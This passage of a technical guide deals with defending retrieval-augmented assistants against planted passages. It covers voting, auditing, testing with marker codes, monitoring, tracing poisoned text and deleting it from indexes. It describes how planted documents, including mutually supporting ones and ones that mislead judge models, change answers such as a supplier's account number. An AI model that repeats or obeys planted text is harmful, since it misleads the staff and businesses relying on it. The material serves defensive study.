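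### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG limits the effect of each planted passage without filtering any out. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. In the simplest case, each passage forms its own group and the software takes the most common answer.

Suppose the clerk's assistant retrieves ten passages about Northgate's account number. If one is planted and the other nine give the real number, the real number wins by nine votes to one. If six are planted, the false number wins six to four. But honest passages often don't contain the answer. A model that reads only a delivery note about Northgate should return "I don't know", which doesn't count as a vote.

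| Planted passages | Honest passages with the real number | Honest passages with no number | Vote, real to false | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 to 1 | Real number |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 to 6 | False number |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 to 1 | Tie |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 to 2 | False number |

Voting returns the real number only if the honest passages that state it outnumber the planted ones. Reading each passage separately also gives a planted passage a full vote, because planted texts such as Zou and colleagues' have to produce the false answer when the model reads nothing else. When the model read five passages together, a single planted one failed to produce the false answer about half the time. Voting therefore protects much better than reading the passages together when planted passages are a minority, and probably worse when they are a majority.

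Limits on write access help voting by reducing the number of planted passages. Suppose approvers catch nine of every ten planted pages, independently of each other, and an attacker submits ten. At least one gets through 65% of the time, but six or more get through only about once in 6,800 attempts. If only one honest passage gives the real number, two planted pages can outvote it, and at least two get through 26% of the time. Assuming independence makes the defence look stronger than it is, because an approver who believes the first false page will probably believe the second. Imperfect write control is still useful for voting if the index has several good pages on the subject.

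The software can also count at most one vote per author, so that six pages from one stolen account count once. This works only if the provenance record is reliable, and it does little for the invoice mailbox, because a stranger can easily write from six addresses. Another option is to give more weight to votes from better-controlled sources. If a page on the policy site counted as five votes and an email as one, a single page would outvote four emails but lose to six. For payment questions, trust tiers that exclude email are safer.

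Some voting defences mathematically guarantee that the answer won't change while the number of planted passages stays below a stated limit. RobustRAG is one, and the survey by Liu and colleagues also cites ReliabilityRAG, a defence for web search that is provably robust according to its title. The guarantee holds only below the stated limit, so an operator whose mailbox accepts email from anyone can't assume that it applies. Edemacu and colleagues make a similar objection to defences that combine several answers, because enough planted texts can dominate what the retriever returns.

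In tests by Yu and colleagues, RobustRAG cut the average attack success rate from 27.5% to 14.3%. It did best on HotpotQA, where the rate fell from 28.6% to 6.1%, and much less well on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where it fell from 62% to 44%. The replies printed in their paper refer to two groups of passages. With only two groups, one planted passage can corrupt half of the answers, leaving no clean majority. Their figures therefore probably understate how well RobustRAG would resist one planted text if it used ten separate answers.

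Answering separately from ten passages takes ten model calls, plus any work needed to combine the answers. The calls can run at the same time, so the delay increases less than the cost. Voting among the answers also works badly when a question depends on more than one passage. To find which suppliers have both an expiring contract and an unpaid invoice, the model has to read the contract and the invoice together, because neither contains the full answer.

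### Keeping retrieved text away from the model that answers

Prompting the model to look for conflicts between passages lowered the attack success rate only from 34% to 24% when Yu and colleagues tested it on SciFact and Natural Questions. Their prompt told the model to check for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and prefer "I don't know" when sources disagreed. The model sometimes pointed out a contradiction in its reasoning and then endorsed the false claim anyway, which they call the monitoring-control gap. The model also said it didn't know in 82% of the attacked cases. The two rates add up to more than 100%, so some replies must have said this and still endorsed the false claim.

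A two-step version did better, cutting the attack's success rate to 10% with two model calls. It first asked the model whether the set of passages was dangerous and, if so, had it answer without them. This wouldn't help with a question about Northgate's account number, which the model can't supply on its own.

Yu and colleagues argue that the model writing the answer should never see raw text from untrusted documents. This is a form of information-flow control, a security technique that restricts which parts of a system can receive which data. Their system, Cordon-MAS, divides the work among four components:

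1. The Extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns each relevant statement into a short record. An email might become "Northgate; has account number; 4471 9902; document 3".
2. The Auditor sees only these records and compares those from different documents.
3. The Gate decides whether the records that passed the audit are enough to answer the question.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer from those records alone.

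The Auditor gives each claim c a risk score:

R(c) = I(c) × (1 − S(c))

S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with c. I measures how much the answer would change without c. The Auditor rejects a claim that scores above 0.65, certifies one that scores 0.45 or less, and withholds anything in between as uncertain. The method assumes that planted text strongly affects the answer but has little support from other documents.

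The table applies the formula to Northgate's account number, with an invented influence of 0.8 for every claim.

| Documents that state a number | Risk of the false number | Risk of the real number | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planted, three honest | 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.80 | 0.8 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.27 | Real number certified |
| One planted, one honest | 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.80 | 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.80 | Both rejected, no answer |
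| Two planted, one honest | 0.8 × (1 − 1/2) = 0.40 | 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.80 | False number certified |

In the last row, the audit rejects the real number and certifies the attacker's. Two emails would be enough to cause this if the supplier page were the only source of the real number. Honest sources can also appear to disagree because of formatting. The software splits text at spaces when it compares claims, so it would treat "4471 3358" and "44713358" as a disagreement.

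Yu and colleagues tested each defence with the same retriever and answering model, retrieving ten passages per question. The attack columns give the share of replies that endorsed the false claim.

| Defence | Average of five question sets | SciFact | Natural Questions | Questions answered when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 62.0% | 8.2% | 100% |
| TrustRAG | 26.0% | 60.0% | 8.2% | 73% |
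| RobustRAG | 14.3% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 60% |

Cordon-MAS refused 40% of ordinary questions. It was right more often when it answered, so the overall share of right answers fell only from about 53% without the defence to about 49%. It needed three or four model calls per question, took 2.2 times as long and cost 2.8 times as much. On HotpotQA, where a question may need facts from several documents, it answered only 40% of questions, because the Extractor treats each document separately. The refusal rate could be higher in a company, where many facts appear on only one page.

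The low attack success rate comes mainly from the Auditor. When Yu and colleagues removed it, the average rate rose from 6% to 41%, even though the Synthesizer still saw only records. (The same paper gives the full system's average as 2.1% in one set of runs and 6% in another.) An undefended system endorsed false claims less often, at 27.5%. Turning documents into records may strip out hidden instructions, but it doesn't correct a false account number. Comparing sources protects the clerk, but how well depends on how many sources the attacker controls.

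Yu and colleagues tested this attack by planting several documents that support each other. 70.3% of the attack's claims passed the audit, and 63.3% of the attempts got through the whole system. In a separate comparison in the paper, the same attack's success rate is only 8% to 10%, but the researchers calculated those figures by scaling other results and didn't judge actual replies. On SciFact, they reported endorsement of 46.9%, which fell to 26.5% after they let the Auditor use the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim was plausible.

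Another attack used five planted documents that presented the false claim as a recent correction. With its plausibility check on, Cordon-MAS cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 26% on SciFact and from 10% to zero on Natural Questions. The check probably works better on familiar facts, so it would add almost nothing against a false claim about a supplier's bank details. Yu and colleagues suggest adding information from outside the documents, such as provenance or digital signatures, so the defence would again depend on knowing who wrote the text.

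Even the results against the ordinary attack vary widely. On SciFact, the success rate against Cordon-MAS was 2% for one random sample of questions and 26.5% for another. With no defence, the rate there was 43% in one of the paper's tests and 65.3% in another. The Extractor produced claims from only 28% of the planted documents that the retriever returned, perhaps in some cases because it failed to read them properly. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that a better Extractor might let more attacks succeed. Their instructions to the Auditor also contain a space for "clean reference claims", although they say the system needs no advance knowledge of which documents are genuine. An operator would need to know where those claims came from before expecting similar results.

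### What the 118 defence papers measured

Liu and colleagues surveyed 118 papers, including *Cordon-MAS*, so their survey helps show how typical these problems are. They searched for papers up to 17 July 2026, and two people coded each one. The table shows how many papers fell into each of their seven groups.

| What the paper measured | Papers |
|---|---|
| Whether answers copy protected wording | 8 |
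| Whether answers leak personal details such as names | 6 |
| Whether an attacker can rebuild documents from embeddings or the index | 7 |
| A mathematical privacy limit or a statistical stand-in for one | 6 |
| Whether the system blocks documents or answers that a user may not have | 26 |
| Whether an owner can detect that a system used its documents | 18 |
| Whether the system resists manipulation and credits the right sources | 47 |

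Only the last group, which the survey calls pipeline integrity, has much to do with planted text. The survey also found that methods such as reranking or rewriting passages appeared in five or six of the seven groups. An operator who reads that a defence "protects" a RAG system therefore needs to check which outcome the researchers measured. The attack success rate alone doesn't show this, because papers use the term for blocked injections, leaked personal details and changed answers.

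Its 0% figure for pipeline integrity does not show how well those defences resist planted text from adaptive attackers. The figure is the share of papers in which an adaptive attacker recovered protected information despite the defence, and it is 38% for papers on copied wording. The papers on pipeline integrity measure whether an attacker changed an answer or the source it cited, not whether anyone recovered protected text.

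The surveyors' ratings of the tests are a better indication. They had little concern about adaptive testing in 51% of the integrity papers, which leaves about 23 of the 47 with weaker tests or none. Adaptive attacks appear among the recorded failures in 45% of the group. One example is the attack on Cordon-MAS that used mutually supporting documents. Of all 118 papers, only 48 received the low-concern rating.

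The survey also counts only 11 papers in which the attacker could ask several questions and adjust each one to the last reply. Such questioning matters more for stealing documents than for planting them, because someone planting text can adapt by learning how the filter works and rewriting the text before the next ingestion run, which may not require any questions.

Of the 118 papers, 108 report that their defence improved protection. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because researchers almost always tested their own defence against attacks they had set up themselves, and the surveyors had some concern about independence in 109 papers. In 72, they had serious concerns about how the researchers handled uncertainty, for example when a paper gave a single success rate with no margin of error. The 2% reported for Cordon-MAS on SciFact is one success in 50 questions, with a 95% confidence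 interval of 0.1% to 10.7%.

The questions in these tests also favour defences that draw on the model's own knowledge, such as TrustRAG. Natural Questions appears in 35 of the papers, HotpotQA in 31 and MS-MARCO in 28, and all three consist mostly of questions about public facts.

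## Testing an index and removing planted text

An operator can't learn from tests on public questions how one company's assistant will behave, and has to measure that directly, preferably on a staging copy of the assistant that staff don't use. The copy should have the live system's model, prompt, passage length, top-k and filters. It also needs its own mailbox, web form and shared drive, with the same permissions as the real ones, because the test starts where outside text comes in.

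### Placing markers

A marker is a harmless invented fact that appears nowhere else, so an operator who sees it in an answer knows where it came from. Northgate's customer might invent a supplier, Larkfield Cartons, and give it a page on the staging policy site with the reference code 5106. The operator then sends a short, ordinary note about Larkfield through each source that an outsider could use, using a different code for each source.

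| Source | Account that writes | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Policy site (the genuine record) | A policy editor | 5106 |
| Invoice mailbox | A private email address | 7218 |
| Shared drive | A supplier's guest account | 8340 |
| Support tickets | A customer's login | 6675 |

Larkfield's code, like Northgate's account number, cannot come from any model's training. The same was true of the made-up details in the articles that Liu and colleagues at Fudan University published.

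The test then runs as follows:

1. Ask all the questions before placing any notes, and confirm that no reply contains one of the codes.
2. Place each note from an account with only the access that an outsider would have.
3. After the next ingestion run, search the index for each code and write down when it appeared.
4. Ask each question in several wordings, in a new conversation each time, from the accounts of people with different permissions.
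5. Record which notes the retriever returned and at what rank.
6. Record separately whether the reply gave the genuine code, a planted code, both or neither.
7. Delete the notes from their sources and repeat the questions until the codes stop appearing.

Steps 5 and 6 measure the two factors in the product rule, the chance of exposure and the chance of a changed answer given exposure. The rank shows how close planted text came to not being retrieved. In the drone experiment by Solanki and colleagues, the planted rule ranked last of the three retrieved for one command, scoring 0.8310 behind genuine rules at 0.8521 and 0.8390. One more genuine rule on that subject could have displaced it.

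After placing test text, the operator should keep asking questions until the slowest source has had time to reach the index. The AI search products that cited the Fudan articles took between 24 hours and more than five days to do so. A company's own index is usually faster, but one round of questions on the day after placement is still not enough.

### What each pattern points to

| In the index | Retrieved | Planted code in the reply | Likely explanation |
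|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | The write controls worked, or ingestion failed |
| Yes | No | No | Better passages outranked the note, or a tier or filter excluded it |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model preferred the genuine record, or a later defence worked |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Nothing stopped the note |
| Any | No | Yes | The text reached the model by a route that the log doesn't cover |

The planted note's absence from the index counts as evidence of working write controls only if the genuine page was indexed. If the assistant can't find 5106 either, the ingestion run probably failed, in which case the test provides no evidence about write access.

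If the index holds the planted note but the retriever never returns it, the operator should find out why. If a trust tier excluded the note because it came from email, it will exclude later emails too. If the note only scored too low, an attacker can write something that matches better, so the operator should exclude the source from retrieval for such questions or stop indexing it.

When the system retrieves a note but the model ignores it, the result is the one most likely to give false comfort. The notes are plain statements that nobody has tuned, so a determined attacker would probably do better, and a newer model may follow planted text more often, as GPT-5.2 did. The operator should record the result as a failure of exposure control, even though the model ignored the note.

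The result in the last row is rare but serious. The code may have come through a live search, an earlier conversation, an agent's memory or the descriptions that a graph-based system writes during ingestion. Until the operator finds the route, they can't use the log to trace a real attack.

### How many questions are enough

Suppose the test produces no changed answers at all. If the true rate of changed answers is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

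p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Independent trials, none with a changed answer | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If 100 trials produce no changed answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 30 trials with no changed answers, it could be as high as about 10%. For a question that staff ask 1,000 times a year, a 3% rate means 30 wrong account numbers. If two answers change in 100 trials, the true rate could be as high as 6.2%.

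If the retriever returned a planted note in only 12 of the 100 trials, the model had 12 chances to repeat it. Even if none of those 12 answers changed, the model could still repeat planted text up to 22% of the time when it reads such a note. The operator can claim the 3% limit for the whole system as tested, but not for the model if an attacker later writes a note that the retriever returns every time.

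All of this assumes independent trials, and trials that share one question are not independent. Asking the same question ten times retrieves nearly the same passages each time, so if the genuine page outranks the note once, it will probably do so in all ten. Statisticians correct for this with an effective number of trials,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of trials per question and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how alike their outcomes are. With ten questions asked ten times each and ρ at 0.5, the 100 trials are worth about 18, and a clean result allows a true rate of about 15%. If the repeats always agree, they are worth only ten trials, and the limit is 26%. Different wordings of one question help more than exact repeats but still share a subject. With time for 100 trials, it is better to ask about 50 invented suppliers in two wordings each than about five in 20.

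Published work has the same difficulty. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five vector databases stop returning an entry after it is deleted. None of the 270 trials failed, which would put the failure rate below 1.1% if the trials were independent, as the paper says they are. But the trials reused 18 entries, testing each on all five databases with three random seeds. Counting only the entries raises the limit to 15%. The real limit lies somewhere between the two. Deletion depends more on the database than on the text, so the operator's own product matters more than either figure.

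### Watching the live index

A staging test covers the system only on the day it is run, so the operator also needs a log of the live system that lets someone reconstruct any answer later. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) lists what the log should hold: the question, the reply, the document identifiers, the boundaries of each passage, and the exact text that went into the prompt. The exact text matters because an attacker can edit the page afterwards, and a change of passage length can make the old identifiers useless. Recording the scores and the versions of the index and model also helps. The log will contain confidential passages, so it needs read permissions at least as strict as those of the sources.

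Logs help after someone notices a wrong answer, but the clerk has no reason to notice one. Northgate will complain when its money doesn't arrive, perhaps weeks later. The operator can get an alert sooner by keeping a list of sensitive questions, running each through the retriever after every ingestion run, and comparing the top-k with the previous result. If a new passage appears in the top-k, the software holds it back and shows someone its text, source and author. With 50 questions in four wordings each and an hourly run, this takes 4,800 searches a day and no calls to a language model.

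The comparison should use a hash of each passage's text as well as its identifier, since an edit to an existing page may leave the identifier unchanged. It should also cover more results than the model reads, perhaps the top ten if the model reads five, because a planted text that ranks seventh for one wording of a question could rank third for another.

Alerts work best on subjects that rarely change. The passages about Northgate's bank details may stay the same for months, so a new one is worth checking. New emails about late deliveries arrive all day, so people would soon stop reading alerts on that subject. For facts with an official record, the software can also ask the whole assistant the question each day and compare the reply with the record. This would catch a wrong number whatever its source.

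### Recovering from a wrong answer

Suppose Northgate calls to say it has received no payment for three weeks, and the clerk finds that the assistant gave the wrong account number. The order of the work that follows matters.

1. Freeze ingestion, so that no more planted text arrives, and copy the index and the logs as evidence. The assistant is still answering from the poisoned index, so switch off payment questions as well.
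2. Trace the wrong answer to its passages. As soon as the false number is known, warn everyone who makes payments.
3. Find everything from the same writer, using the provenance records. Search also for the false number in other people's documents, because a colleague may have copied it in good faith.
4. Correct the source. Restore the last approved version of the page, remove the email from every mailbox that feeds the index, and close the account or the route that let the text in.
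5. Rebuild the index from the corrected sources, and put the sensitive questions to the new index before the live assistant uses it.
6. Clear the caches, including stored answers, stored search results, saved conversations and agents' memories. A cache cleared before the rebuild would fill up again from the old index.
7. Tell the people who received wrong answers. The log can list every reply whose prompt contained a planted passage, whether or not the reply repeated the false number. Each person needs the correct fact and the date of the wrong answer, so that they can check what they did with it.

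Only then should ingestion restart, with the staging test repeated on the route that the attacker used.

### Tracing the answer to its passages

When the false answer is an account number, searching the logged passages for that number may be enough to find the planted text. Tracing is harder when the planted text implies the false answer or changes a procedure. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for such cases called RAGForensics. It starts from the user's question and the reported wrong answer, retrieves the top-k passages, and has a language model judge separately whether each one pushes towards that answer, ignoring whether the answer is true. The tool sets aside the passages that do, retrieves again from what remains, and stops when it has found k passages that the model considers harmless.

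Removing one planted passage lets the next one move up in the search results, so it is important to repeat the search after a removal. An operator who deletes only the five passages behind the wrong answer may find five more planted passages in their place.

The researchers tested RAGForensics against three attacks that aim at a chosen answer, on three public question collections, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. They planted five texts per question and retrieved five. RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. When the attacker knew about the tool and added text to mislead its judge, it missed at most 4.7%. A cheaper method, in which the assistant itself explains which passages it used, missed between 17% and 33% of PoisonedRAG's texts.

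These figures don't hold for every attack. In *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), much the same team tested RAGForensics again. It missed at most 1% of the texts planted to give a chosen answer on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but between 54% and 87% of the texts planted to make the assistant refuse. After the researchers removed the texts it found, the refusal attacks still worked on 55% to 97% of the questions across five collections. They attribute this to instructions in the planted texts that mislead the model judging them.

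Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, relies less on one model's opinion. It ranks the whole index by similarity to the question, then has the assistant answer from the first five passages, the next five, and so on. It stops once half of the batches no longer reproduce the wrong answer. If only the first batch reproduces it, the search ends after ten passages, and if the first two do, it ends after 20. The tool then scores each passage on three measures:

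- how close its embedding is to the question's
- how well a language model can predict the question from the passage
- how well the model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question

It averages the three, splits the passages into two groups by score, and treats the higher-scoring group as planted. In the published tests it missed almost no planted text, including in the refusal attacks, and wrongly flagged at most about 3% of harmless texts. Rewording the question raised the miss rate to no more than 2% on Natural Questions. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost less than a tenth of a cent.

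RAGOrigin's last step always puts some passages in the higher group, even if the assistant made a mistake and nobody planted anything. To check for this, the RAGForensics paper proposes that the operator remove the traced passages and ask the question again. If the wrong answer comes back, the researchers conclude that no attack caused it. But the same thing would happen if the tool had missed the planted text, so when the wrong answer is a refusal, the operator should try a second method before closing the case. Neither tool can distinguish an attacker from a careless colleague, because a false number copied in good faith pushes the assistant towards the wrong answer as strongly as the original.

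A traced passage may also be mostly correct. If someone changed one sentence in a long supplier page, deleting the whole passage also removes the correct delivery terms. Cui and Liu's tool, RAGCharacter, looks for the few words responsible by masking suspect words in the logged prompt and running the model again to see whether the wrong answer disappears. An operator can do the same by hand if the log kept the exact text. One replay is weak evidence because a model can answer the same prompt differently twice, so it is worth running each version several times.

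### Why the source comes before the index

Deleting a passage only from the index often fails because the ingestion software reads the source again. If an operator deletes a false paragraph from the index at 10:00 but leaves it on the wiki, the hourly run at 11:00 may treat it as missing and restore it. Other software copies only pages that have changed since the last run, so the paragraph returns at the next full re-index, perhaps months later, when nobody is checking for it.

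Correcting the source alone isn't enough either. In the ConfusedPilot tests, Copilot kept using a deleted report for a short time, and some ingestion software adds new documents but never removes old ones. An index restored from a backup made between the planting and the clean-up will contain the planted text again, so the operator should label those backups or destroy them once the investigation ends.

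### What a deleted entry leaves behind

Many vector databases store embeddings in a graph called HNSW, which links each entry to its near neighbours. A search follows these links towards the entries closest to the question. Removing an entry would break the links around it, so the software usually marks the entry as deleted, skips it in the results and leaves it in the graph. *VectorMaton* (2026) describes a search index design that handles deletion this way, and notes that the marked entries still take up space and may slow searches as they accumulate.

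*Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examined whether deleted entries remain on disk. The researchers put 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB, a widely used vector database, and deleted 500. Queries no longer returned the deleted records, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the index file. The type of FAISS index they tested had no delete function. For Weaviate, they could only infer the same behaviour, because the files grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletion. They also reconstructed 25.5% of the people's names from the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies.

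That is a serious problem for a company that has promised to erase someone's data, but it matters much less for planted text, which does harm only when the retriever returns it. In the 270 checks by Mukkuzhi and colleagues, no deleted entry appeared in the first 40 results.

Mukkuzhi and colleagues argue that deleted entries still shape what the retriever returns, but a perfect deletion would also produce the effect they measured. When they deleted the top-ranked passage, the average embedding of the top five passages shifted by a median of 0.15. In 53 of 54 comparisons, this shift was larger than when they deleted a similar passage from outside the top five. Deleting the top passage brings the sixth into the top five and changes the average, whereas deleting a passage from outside the top five may change nothing. The shift also persisted after a full rebuild, as one would expect if it came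 from losing the passage and not from a trace left in the graph. Their proper test, which they define but could not run on deployed systems, would compare the index with one that never held the entry.

Chakraborttii and colleagues compared marking entries as deleted with actually removing them, and report that 95% of the neighbours returned were different. They searched for the deleted entries, where the difference should be greatest. So there is some evidence that marked entries affect the results of nearby searches, but none that they bring back a false account number.

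Rebuilding is still worthwhile, because the database may not clear out deleted entries for a long time. *SVFusion* (2026), a search system for graphics processors, makes small repairs where most of an entry's neighbours are gone, but cleans up fully only after a set share of entries, such as 20%, has been deleted. In an index of 20,000 passages, that would take 4,000 deletions. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds its index after about 100 deletions. An operator removing a dozen planted passages would reach neither threshold and would have to start the rebuild by hand.

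### Summaries, graphs and memories

Rebuilding an index from clean sources doesn't help if the system keeps text it generated from the planted text, such as summaries. *Amnesia by Design, Memory By Necessity* (2026) separates five levels of deletion, from removing the stored file to certifying that nobody can recover the content. The lowest two, removing the file and removing its index entry, are ordinary database operations. They don't change summaries that already include the content, so those have to be repaired separately.

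In graph-based systems, text derived from a planted document can remain after the document is deleted. *Lightfoot* (2026) reports a source code review of 17 open-source frameworks for retrieval from graphs, in which only five could delete a document and none documented or tested that the result matched a graph that had never contained it. A description that merges several documents must be rewritten without the planted one, and the reports that some of these systems write about whole groups of items can't be traced to particular documents. Until a framework passes such a test, the safe course is to rebuild the entire graph.

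Agents can copy planted text into more places. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, a deleted fact may survive in logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and stored skills. The software can trace the fact through all of these only if it recorded the sources of each item, including each summary. If those records are missing, an operator can still use dates. If the planted email arrived on 3 March, every summary and memory the agents have written since then is suspect. Deleting them all takes less work than checking each one for a wrong account number, which may appear in a different form.
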